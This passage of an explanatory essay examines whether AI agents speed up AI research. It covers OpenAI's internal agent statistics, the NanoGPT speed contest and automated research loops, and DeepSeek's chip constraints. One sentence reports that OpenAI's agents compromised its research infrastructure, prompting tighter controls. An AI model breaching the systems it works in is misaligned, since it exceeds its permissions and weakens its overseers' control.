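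OpenAI had described its method in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI classifier examines researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and looks for evidence that the agent succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome and omitted points from its graph if they were based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI updated the method for November, so figures from the two reports may not be comparable.

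Staff chose which tasks to delegate, so the tasks are not a random sample of research. The figures understate the agents' improvement if staff hand over harder tasks as agents get better, and overstate it if staff learn what agents can't do and stop asking for it. OpenAI warned that changes in delegation may explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Excluding uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better than they are on work that is hard to check, which is where they should be weakest according to the process view.

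Success also depends heavily on the type of work. The table gives OpenAI's figures, two of them from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Work given to agents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
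| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25% |

The success rate is lowest for engineering, although the agents in the shadow evaluations did engineering well. This is probably because those agents wrote their own small programs, whereas serving code is part of a large system that many people depend on. A low success rate can still be useful. Speed is easy to measure, so three failures matter little if the fourth attempt works. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with independently finding several ways to serve models more efficiently.

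Interviews with staff give more evidence about judgement. Infobae reports that pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents struggle to plan experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

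Much of the effort of using agents therefore goes into checking their work. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Even on tasks that short, one result in five is wrong, and someone has to find it.

Suppose a researcher spends an eight-hour day checking agents' attempts at three-hour tasks, and each check takes half an hour. The researcher can check 16 attempts. If 23% are good, the day yields 11 hours' worth of finished work, and if 46% are good, it yields 22. More chips would allow more attempts, but the researcher would have no time to check them. Under those conditions the process view is right, and one person can't produce more than about 2.8 days' work a day until agents become more reliable or checking becomes faster.

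### Agents and experiments on the same chips

The median OpenAI researcher used about $600 of agent time a day in mid-August, at the prices customers pay. By October the figure was $2,400, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, researchers used $23,000 a day. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a few researchers seemed comfortable with many agents while most used them sparingly. By mid-October, more than two thirds were running at least four agents at once at some point, and over 10% at least 16. This spread is roughly what Lambert described, but use was still rising fast.

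All these agents run on accelerators that could be running experiments. OpenAI reported that agents' share of its research compute rose a hundredfold in six months, but it didn't report the share itself. If the share started at 0.01%, agents now use 1% of the chips and have hardly affected experiments, but if it started at 0.5%, they now use half. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data that would settle this. Usage per person grew at a similar rate. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that agent output for the typical research employee has risen 124-fold since December.

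OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its compute, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. If staff regard the two losses as equally bad, we can estimate how much each input matters to them. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, with a weight of α on compute,

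$$0.7^{\alpha} = 0.6^{1-\alpha}$$

which gives α ≈ 0.59. This is close to the two thirds suggested by labs' spending and far above the 0.22 implied by the AI 2027 interviews. It also counts against the process view, on which researchers should part with chips more readily than with colleagues. The same calculation implies that losing the agents would slow a team by about 19%. These are answers to a hypothetical question, though, and respondents may have disagreed about whether a team's compute includes the chips that run its agents.

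OpenAI's response to a security problem shows that its researchers had uses for more chips than they had. In July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it tightened its controls. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra further, because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. OpenAI reports that work on other models expanded enough to make up about 85% of the fall. If the lab had been short only of ideas, many of the freed chips would have sat idle. The replacement experiments may, however, have been less valuable than the originals.

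The time that agents worked per researcher had risen elevenfold since May, but this had not yet produced a comparable surge in capability. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, and the two figures come from different versions of the index. Much of the agents' work went into models that OpenAI had not finished, so its effect may come later. A small effect would fit the process view and the hardware view equally well, since on both views extra agent labour adds little by itself.

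### How a limit on checking becomes a limit on chips

In September OpenAI wrote that compute "may become more important over time as other bottlenecks diminish". If each of the 16 tasks that the researcher checks in a day includes an experiment that takes ten GPU-hours, the experiments keep about seven GPUs busy round the clock. If better tools cut the checking time per task from half an hour to three minutes, the same person can check 160 tasks a day. The experiments then need about 67 GPUs, and the agents need ten times as many chips as before. A lab with only seven GPUs per researcher would now be limited by chips instead of people.

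Part of this shift has already happened in debugging. Several OpenAI teams that held help sessions for researchers saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them because agents now solve many of the problems. The same could happen with judgement. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, labs could use the reviewers' verdicts to train better agents by reinforcement learning. Their experiment can't show whether the reviewers are good enough, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. This training would also use a lot of chips, since an agent has to carry out a piece of research for each verdict.

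Once agents do nearly all the work, a lab with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between agents and experiments. Let A be the chips that run agents, E the chips that run experiments, and q the amount of research an agent does per chip. If we put qA in place of research effort and E in place of compute in the CES formula, progress is fastest when

$$\frac{A}{E} = \left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^{\sigma} q^{\,\sigma-1}$$

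With equal weights and σ = 1, the lab should split its chips evenly between agents and experiments, however good its agents become. With the manufacturing value, ρ = −0.4, a lab whose agents become a hundred times as productive should cut their share of the chips from half to about 21% and give the rest to experiments. Progress then becomes 4.9 times as fast, compared with 3.9 times with an even split. When the inputs are complements, better agents eventually free up chips for experiments.

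OpenAI has so far done the opposite, moving chips from experiments to agents, but its agents are still taking over work from people, and the formula doesn't account for that. Its choices will be more informative once agents do most of the research and are still improving. At that point, a lab that moves chips back to experiments is treating agents and experiments as complements, while one that gives agents a growing share is treating them as substitutes.

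## Improvements found on small hardware

A group with a single rented machine can't run near-frontier experiments, but it can run thousands of small ones. Their value depends on how many improvements the group can find this way and how many of those still help in a large model. The best public record of such work comes from a contest to train a language model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible on one machine.

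### The GPT-2 speed contest

In *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had already reached that loss in 45 minutes with a copy of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Contestants may change the network, the training method and the code, but not the text. Results vary by chance, so they have to submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target.

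| Date | Record time | What set the record |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's version |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better learning rate, newer encoding of word order |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new training method |
| Mid-October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | Several small changes to the network |
| November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | A faster library that also handles longer passages |
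| January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | Several changes to attention and to Muon |
| June 2026 | 77 seconds | Changes found by an automated research system |

By early 2025 the fastest program needed 0.73 billion tokens of text instead of 10 billion, so nearly all of the speed-up by that point came from learning more from each token.

The contest's best-known product is Muon, a training method that adjusts each layer's matrix of numbers after each batch of text. The usual adjustment is large in a few directions and tiny in the rest. If that adjustment is the matrix $G = USV^{\top}$, where S holds its size in each direction, Muon uses approximately $UV^{\top}$, which is about the same size in all of them. Jordan reports that this makes training about 1.5 times as efficient in its use of text and adds less than 2% to the running time. Several of Muon's details came from an even smaller contest to train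 an image classifier as fast as possible.

METR (2026) classified the 77 records set up to March 2026, which together made training 31 times as fast. Ideas imported from papers and software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas for 3.0, and inventions for 1.6. Much of the early progress therefore came from catching up with published research. A third of the later records were inventions, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the improvements from 2025 had not appeared anywhere else. Between January 2025 and April 2026, after most of the borrowing was over, contestants cut the time by another 57%, roughly doubling the speed each year on the same eight chips.

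In July, METR (2026) interviewed two contestants who had set 25 of the records between them. Each had spent $3,000–4,000 on computing, and they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They recalled spending an average of 24 hours on each of six contributions. At that rate, 25 records took about 600 hours, worth $90,000 at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, and computing made up about 7% of the total cost. If an input's share of spending approximates how much it matters, compute has a weight of about 0.07 in this contest, compared with roughly two thirds in large labs. The contest probably attracts people because its experiments are cheap, so the low figure is weak evidence about research that needs larger models.

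METR also estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, and that this hardly changed as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, so ideas did not become noticeably harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

### From 35-fold to 700-fold

The contest's 35-fold speed-up since 2024 is only part of the 700-fold fall since 2019 that Cunningham and colleagues report. METR's review of the records cites a nearly identical estimate of 707 by their co-author Parker Whitfill. That estimate compares training times on the same hardware, so it excludes gains from cheaper and faster chips. The contest started from a 2024 program that already ran efficiently on modern chips and learned from better text than GPT-2 had, so another factor of about 20 must have come earlier.

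In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach, lead author of the study of LSTMs and Transformers, estimated what could fill the gap. He attributes a factor of about 10 for the smallest GPT-2 to data, partly because the text was better and partly because OpenAI had apparently trained on the same text many times. Better use of the chips gives another factor of about 2.25. Multiplying 31 by 10 and 2.25 gives almost exactly 700. Some of this agreement is luck, since the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four and the 2.25 comes from the largest GPT-2, not the smallest. Without the factor for data, the product is about 70, close to the 75-fold fall in cost that METR cites from Gundlach.

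METR's summary of Whitfill's analysis divides the total differently, with the calculation needed falling by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or about 27 to 41 over seven years. The remaining factor of 17 to 26 would then come from getting more calculation per second out of the same chips, for example by using numbers with fewer bits. The two analyses give fairly similar figures for how much less calculation the contest's model needs, but they differ on what else has changed since 2019.

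Karpathy's figure of 600, by contrast, measures the fall in the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the documentation of Karpathy's public training program, OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019 to train the largest GPT-2 on 32 Google chips for a week. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that in January 2026 he beat that model's test score in three hours for about $73, and that many of the gains came from the speed contest. Gundlach estimates that cheaper chips account for about a factor of 10, which leaves a factor of 60 for software.

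That $73 run uses about 4.3×10^19 FLOP. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that developing the Transformer took 4×10^19 FLOP, about what one machine provides in three hours.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In 2026 Karpathy gave this kind of small-scale research to an AI agent. The project, called autoresearch, runs on one GPU and has three main files. The first contains a person's instructions to the agent. The second, which the agent may not edit, prepares the data and measures the results. The third, about 630 lines long, defines the model and how to train it.

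The agent reads the instructions and the training code, then makes a change, such as raising a learning rate. It trains a small model for exactly five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. If the result beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous code and tries something else. The loop can run unattended all night.

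In an early published run of 83 trials, the agent kept 15 changes, according to *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* from Garry's List. The trials took about seven hours of training, which would cost about $21 at the $3 per chip-hour implied by Karpathy's $73 run, not counting the cost of the agent. Most of the kept changes adjusted existing settings. For example, the agent halved the batch size, which fitted more updates into each five-minute trial, and shortened the stretches of text the model looked back over.

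A longer run used a 12-layer model. According to VibeCodeHQ, a site about AI coding, the run lasted about 48 hours and produced roughly 20 improvements, all of which also helped 24-layer models. Deeper models are also wider in Karpathy's program, so a 24-layer model has about eight times as many parameters as a 12-layer one.

### What agents add to the contest

A rule that keeps any change with a better score will sometimes keep one that scored better by luck. METR saw this when it gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve the contest record of March 2026, which was 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their programs. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants. If that many variants all just missed the target loss, a test with a 1% error rate would still pass six or seven of them on average.

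After reruns, Claude Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At METR's estimate of $2,500 in wages per 1%, a person would have gained about 4% for $10,000. The agents were better value only for small budgets, up to about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Other agents had already made some of the improvements in the record these two started from, so some of the easy gains were probably gone.

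Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most of these runs, compared with about 7% for the two human contestants. METR mostly blames its own set-up, which gave each agent 32 GPUs around the clock. But replacing people with agents should cause some shift like this even for tiny models, because the agents' thinking costs little and chips become the main expense. More chips would probably not have helped much. METR expects that a thriftier set-up would have cut the cost without raising the largest gain, so the agents were also short of good ideas.

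Newer models do better. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, from the AI company Prime Intellect, covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the contest where only the training method can be changed and the score is the number of training steps. People had reduced the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, while Opus 4.8 closed 39%. The agents had no internet access, but Prime Intellect found that every successful technique resembled something already in the literature. In earlier runs, which used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, the company found that agents were good at tuning and combining methods but needed new human records to keep improving.

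One automated system has also beaten people's best result, which is harder than matching their past ones. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that runs many lines of experiments at once and uses the results to choose the next ones. Wang (2026) reported that in June the system cut the contest record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. That is a 3% gain, which would take a person about 48 hours at METR's rate.

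### Faster code and its ceiling

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a similar loop. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the models then build on the best versions. Karpathy's agent looks for ways to make a model learn more in five minutes, whereas some of AlphaEvolve's best-known results came from making existing calculations run faster. Its improvements to low-level code cut the training time of one of Google's large models by 1%.

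A lab can test such changes on a single chip, without training anything, by checking that the new code gives the same answers as the old code in less time. A large training run repeats the same calculation an enormous number of times, so most of the saving carries over. This is one kind of research in which the size of the frontier model barely affects how much compute an experiment needs.

Amdahl's law limits the gains, though. If a piece of code accounts for a fraction f of the training time and becomes s times as fast, the total time falls from 1 to

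$$1 - f + \frac{f}{s}$$

Making 5% of the work run 1.25 times as fast saves 1%. Making it instantaneous would save only 5%.

The chip's peak speed also limits how much better code can speed up the whole program. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists the share of peak speed that large training systems have reached: 30% for Nvidia's Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, 55% for MegaScale in 2024 and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. Code that reached peak speed would have made MegaScale 1.8 times as fast and Llama 4 2.6 times as fast. Number formats with fewer bits raise the peak itself, and contestants already use 8-bit numbers in one layer, but there are few bits left to remove.

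Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that there is always a limit to how far people can optimise one set-up. Davidson's definition of a software intelligence explosion requires a 100,000-fold gain, or about 17 doublings. Faster code for existing chips could supply one or two of those doublings. New chips and network designs will need new code, but writing it mostly recovers speed that the old code had already reached.

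Gundlach estimates that better use of the chips contributed a factor of only 1.1 to the contest's progress between 2024 and 2026, and that the rest came from reducing the amount of calculation needed. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on these reductions. Gundlach thinks the calculation needed could fall by several more factors of ten if contestants could make larger changes to the network.

### Whether small gains survive in large models

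Most of the contest's gain in efficiency seems to carry over to a larger model. In October 2024, Jordan used the contest's program to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the usual size. It matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version, about 2.5 times as much. At the time, the program trained the small model about 3.5 times as fast as Karpathy's, though speed and cost on different targets aren't strictly comparable. The usual objection to this work is that many changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one, and Jordan agrees that some of the contest's methods are unlikely to scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network.

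Gundlach found much the same thing across the contest's two tracks, for models of 124 million and 350 million parameters. Most of the progress on the larger track came from copying improvements found on the smaller one. The gains were slightly bigger in small models, which suggests that a few tricks work only at one size. Gundlach also compared the contest with the earlier laboratory experiments, which imply that efficiency improved 2.85-fold between 2019 and 2023. The contest's average rate implies 6.8-fold, which is another warning sign. Gundlach suspects that contestants have partly tuned their programs to the contest, though the laboratory study may also have missed some real improvements.

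All these models are tiny by current standards. Muon is much stronger evidence that improvements found on small models also work on large ones, because developers have since used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. But Muon is the contest's most famous success, and the typical record is unlikely to do as well. The contest's maintainer told METR that the agents' improvements were "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

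A common failure is that settings tuned on a small model don't suit a larger one. According to nanochat's documentation on Mintlify, the batch size Karpathy had tuned on a 12-layer model was wrong for a 26-layer one. The fix was a rule that calculates the batch size from the size of the model. A technique called muP similarly rescales the learning rates and initial weights as the network gets wider. In both cases, researchers use small runs to find a rule, then use it to calculate the value for the large run.

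Another safeguard is to test a change at several sizes and see whether its advantage grows, holds or shrinks. This would also catch some improvements that a five-minute trial may reject because they help only at larger sizes. Better methods of this kind would raise the extrapolation factor in Whitfill and Wu's model, but they would still miss changes whose only benefit is to keep very large runs stable.

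None of this evidence shows how often changes that help small models also help much larger ones. The contest's history lists only successes, and Karpathy's 20 changes all came from one run. Measuring this would require taking a random sample of changes that helped small models and testing each in a much larger one. At the size of Karpathy's GPT-2 run, an outside group could test 20 changes separately for about $1,500. At 10^23 FLOP, still well below today's largest training runs, each test would cost about $170,000 at the same price per FLOP.

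## DeepSeek: a lab short of chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab backed by the investment firm High-Flyer, trains models thousands of times larger than those in the speed contest. The contest's entrants chose to work on one machine, whereas US export controls limit which accelerators DeepSeek can buy. Its results are the best-known evidence of how far software can make up for restricted hardware.

### The V3 run of 2024

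DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened to meet the export rules of the time. Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that the change cut the speed of the links between chips in the same machine from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. They add that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the lab to just over 2,000.

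The rules have since changed. According to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*, by November 2026 Nvidia could sell China its H20 and H200 chips but not the newer Blackwell generation, with the US government taking 25% of the sales.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training of V3 at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks on that cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated that this figure covers only the final run, not earlier research and trial runs. If the final run took the same share of compute spending as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (roughly 10–23%), all the compute behind V3 would have cost about $25–58 million.

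### Designing a model around weaker chips

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. It is a mixture of experts. In most of its layers, a router picks eight of 256 small networks, called experts, for each token, and one more expert processes every token. Training took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters on every token.

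The chosen experts are often on different chips, so tokens have to be sent between chips, and the H800's slower links made this slow. At first, V3's chips spent about as long communicating as calculating. DeepSeek therefore made the router pick experts on at most four machines per token. Each token crosses the slow network once per machine, then moves over the faster links inside that machine. DeepSeek also scheduled the work so that the chips calculated on one batch while the data for another was moving. This hid nearly all of the delay, although up to 20 of each chip's processor cores had to handle the traffic.

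Running a model also takes a lot of memory. A Transformer normally stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token it has read, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. DeepSeek's models store one much shorter list and rebuild both from it. If $h_t$ is the model's internal description of token t, then

$$c_t = W^{D}h_t,\qquad k_t = W^{K}c_t,\qquad v_t = W^{V}c_t$$

The model learns the three matrices W during training, and the chip only has to store c, plus a few numbers for word order. V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52. The saving helps researchers as well as customers, because a model generates a huge number of attempts during reinforcement learning.

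DeepSeek also did most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. This halves the memory those numbers need and the data sent when tokens are routed to experts, and in theory it doubles the speed of calculation. But rounding errors can build up, especially since the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds 8-bit products. To limit this, DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale and regularly moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip. In trials, the loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run.

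In the larger of these trials, DeepSeek trained a model of about 230 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text, which works out at about 4% of the compute of V3's final run. The comparison needed two such runs, so testing this one idea took about 8% as much compute as training V3, and the $5.576 million does not include it. Zhao and colleagues describe the lab's usual method as extensive tests on small models, a little tuning at large scale, and then a single full run. DeepSeek could do without full-size experiments, but it still needed trials far larger than most outside groups could run.

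### Why V3 needed so little compute

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million chip-hours with the 30.84 million, about 11 times as many, that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama performed about as well as V3 or worse. On DeepSeek's own tests, V3 also roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but neither company has published its training compute, so outsiders cannot say how much less DeepSeek used.

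General software progress explains part of the difference. Meta released Llama 3.1 about five months before V3, and at the yearly rates of three- to tenfold discussed earlier, five months of progress would account for a factor of 1.6 to 2.6, leaving a factor of four to seven. Mixture of experts could account for all of the rest, since the two studies that Tillman cites found sevenfold and twentyfold gains. DeepSeek refined this technique, which researchers elsewhere were using by 2017. Llama 3.1 didn't use it, so comparing the two models makes V3 look more exceptional than it was.

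The reported cost is also close to what standard formulas predict. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies them to V3's size and predicts 2.9×10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. This makes DeepSeek's figure more believable, but it doesn't explain why a model trained at that cost performed so well.

DeepSeek's engineering is hard to separate from general progress because much of it made known ideas work on restricted hardware. Overlapping communication with computation could at most have halved the training time, and 8-bit arithmetic could at most have halved it again. The lab therefore needed as little as a quarter of the chip-hours that a straightforward program would have needed to train the same model. That is a large gain, but a chip's peak speed limits gains of this kind.

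Critics point instead to distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that Chinese labs owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of the leading ones deny this. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the US was escalating its accusations of AI theft. DeepSeek has described distilling from its own models, and trained V3 partly on worked answers from an R1-series model. In the V4 report, DeepSeek says it included outside models in a coding comparison with Claude models "strictly for evaluation purposes", which doesn't answer the wider charge of distillation.

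Distillation could explain some of DeepSeek's test scores, but not its savings in calculation, memory and traffic, which come from the model's design. A model that learns from a stronger model's answers avoids much of the trial and error behind them, which another lab has already used compute to do. To the extent that DeepSeek did this with American models, its results show how little compute a lab needs to follow the leaders, and are weaker evidence of how far it could get alone on the same chips. How much distillation contributed is unknown.

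### What DeepSeek says about its limits

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the lab admitted that its new model knew less about the world than the leading American ones. It attributed the gap to using less training compute and planned larger training runs.

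Test scores from 2026 fit that explanation. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* compares DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash with Claude Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Without tools, the DeepSeek model scored 36.8 and Opus 5 scored 56.3. When both could search and run code, the DeepSeek model scored 63.9 and Opus 5 scored 63.6. A shortage of training compute apparently matters less when a model can look facts up.

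The shortage also affects how many people can use the models. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) quotes a footnote in which DeepSeek said a lack of high-end compute limited its service for V4-Pro, the larger version of V4. The lab expected to cut the price sharply once Huawei shipped enough of its new Ascend 950 systems. Agents that help with research need the same kind of capacity. In a DeepSeek survey of 85 of its developers and researchers who used V4-Pro for coding, 52% said it was ready to be their main coding model and another 39% leaned towards yes.

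Money and staffing had also become problems for DeepSeek. According to a report by the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, translated by ChinaTalk, the lab put off training a model to generate images and other media because it lacked both computing power and cash. It had also lost core researchers to competitors, and by April 2026 it was looking for outside investors.

Other Chinese labs complain of the same shortage. According to Global Times' *China’s full-stack AI ecosystem matures as more models are being trained*, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and named computing power as the biggest constraint. He said the team had responded by redesigning the whole system, which made it 55 times as efficient as two months earlier. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, doesn't explain what that figure measures. But Yan's account fits Cunningham and colleagues'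 suggestion that labs unable to enlarge their runs would look for ideas that use the chips better.

### V4 and the chips behind it

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, its main training took about 9.7×10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3's. At the industry's growth rate of four to five times a year, training compute would have risen six- to ninefold in the 16 months between the two models. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, but it suggests DeepSeek's training runs grew much more slowly than those of its rivals.

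Better software made up some of the difference. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the base version of the smaller model, V4-Flash, beat V3.2's base version on most tests. By the same estimate, training V4-Flash took a quarter less calculation than training V3. On texts of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the calculation per token and 10% of the stored keys and values that V3.2 needed. DeepSeek also trained most of V4 with Muon, the method from the GPT-2 speed contest, which has now worked in a run with more than a million times the compute of a contest entry.

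DeepSeek estimated in April that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning, and ChinaTalk thought the gap was wider. In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the newer model outscored GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on some benchmarks, but that early outside evidence suggested good value for money more than a clear lead.

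By late November, Tom's Hardware put Chinese labs in general up to nine months behind the leaders. On an index that combines many tests, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. If effective compute at the frontier grows about tenfold a year, a lab six months behind has about a third of the leaders' effective compute, and one nine months behind has less than a fifth.

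Several changes at about the same time could each have widened the gap. American labs made distillation harder. The US Department of Commerce tightened its rules for data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases because it had fewer chips. American labs also released much stronger models, and the makers of the index changed their tests. The wider gap therefore can't show whether Chinese labs had depended more on foreign chips or on foreign models' outputs.

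V4 is also a poor test of what software can do on old hardware. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* presented evidence that DeepSeek had started both V4 models on Blackwell chips. Training begins from random numbers, and the pattern in which a chip generates them depends on how many processor cores it has. Traces of those numbers survive in the finished model. The researchers searched about six trillion combinations of settings for ones that reproduced the traces. The best match expected by chance was about 8 standard deviations, but the six Chinese models with Blackwell patterns matched at 49 or more. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

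This is strong evidence about which chips generated the starting numbers but weaker evidence about the rest of the training, and it doesn't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* had earlier relayed a Reuters report in which a US official said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

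Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, assuming they did all the training. That is about as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, but each one is much faster. In that case, faster chips would explain much of the threefold growth in training compute, and the improvement from V3 to V4 would be partly due to chips that export controls were meant to keep out of China.

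### Huawei's accelerators

DeepSeek had early trouble moving away from Nvidia chips. According to unnamed insiders in the 36Kr report, it had a serious training failure in mid-2025 while adapting to different chips, and V4 was late partly because the lab was moving its training software to Huawei's Ascend chips. The insiders also mention disagreements about the direction of training, so the chips may not have been the only cause. ChinaTalk concludes that DeepSeek ultimately trained V4 on Nvidia chips.

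Running finished models on Ascend has gone better. DeepSeek tested a faster program for V4's experts on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and in December 2026 it published the software it uses to serve models on Ascend. That software produces 138 tokens a second for a single user at typical inputs of about 98,000 tokens.

Training on Huawei chips has advanced in stages. A team was reported in June to have done V4-Pro's post-training on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training is a much easier test than training a model from scratch. It took only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, although labs have since put much more compute into it. In June, Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*).

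Since then, other Chinese companies have trained whole models on domestic chips. Global Times reports that China Telecom used 8,192 Ascend 910C chips to train Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion parameters and is about the size of V4-Flash. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei changed the model's design to suit the chips, which raised training speed by 15–30%. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 domestic accelerators, and Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia patterns in that model. Large training runs are therefore possible without Nvidia chips. It is less clear whether they can produce a model close to the frontier, because the best Chinese model on the November index has traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

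DeepSeek may next train its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a Chinese newspaper's report based on industry sources (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The training would reportedly use the Ascend 950 and take place in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). In September, Reuters reported that the two companies had built programming tools and a system that joins 128 Ascend 950s (*DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools*, 2026).

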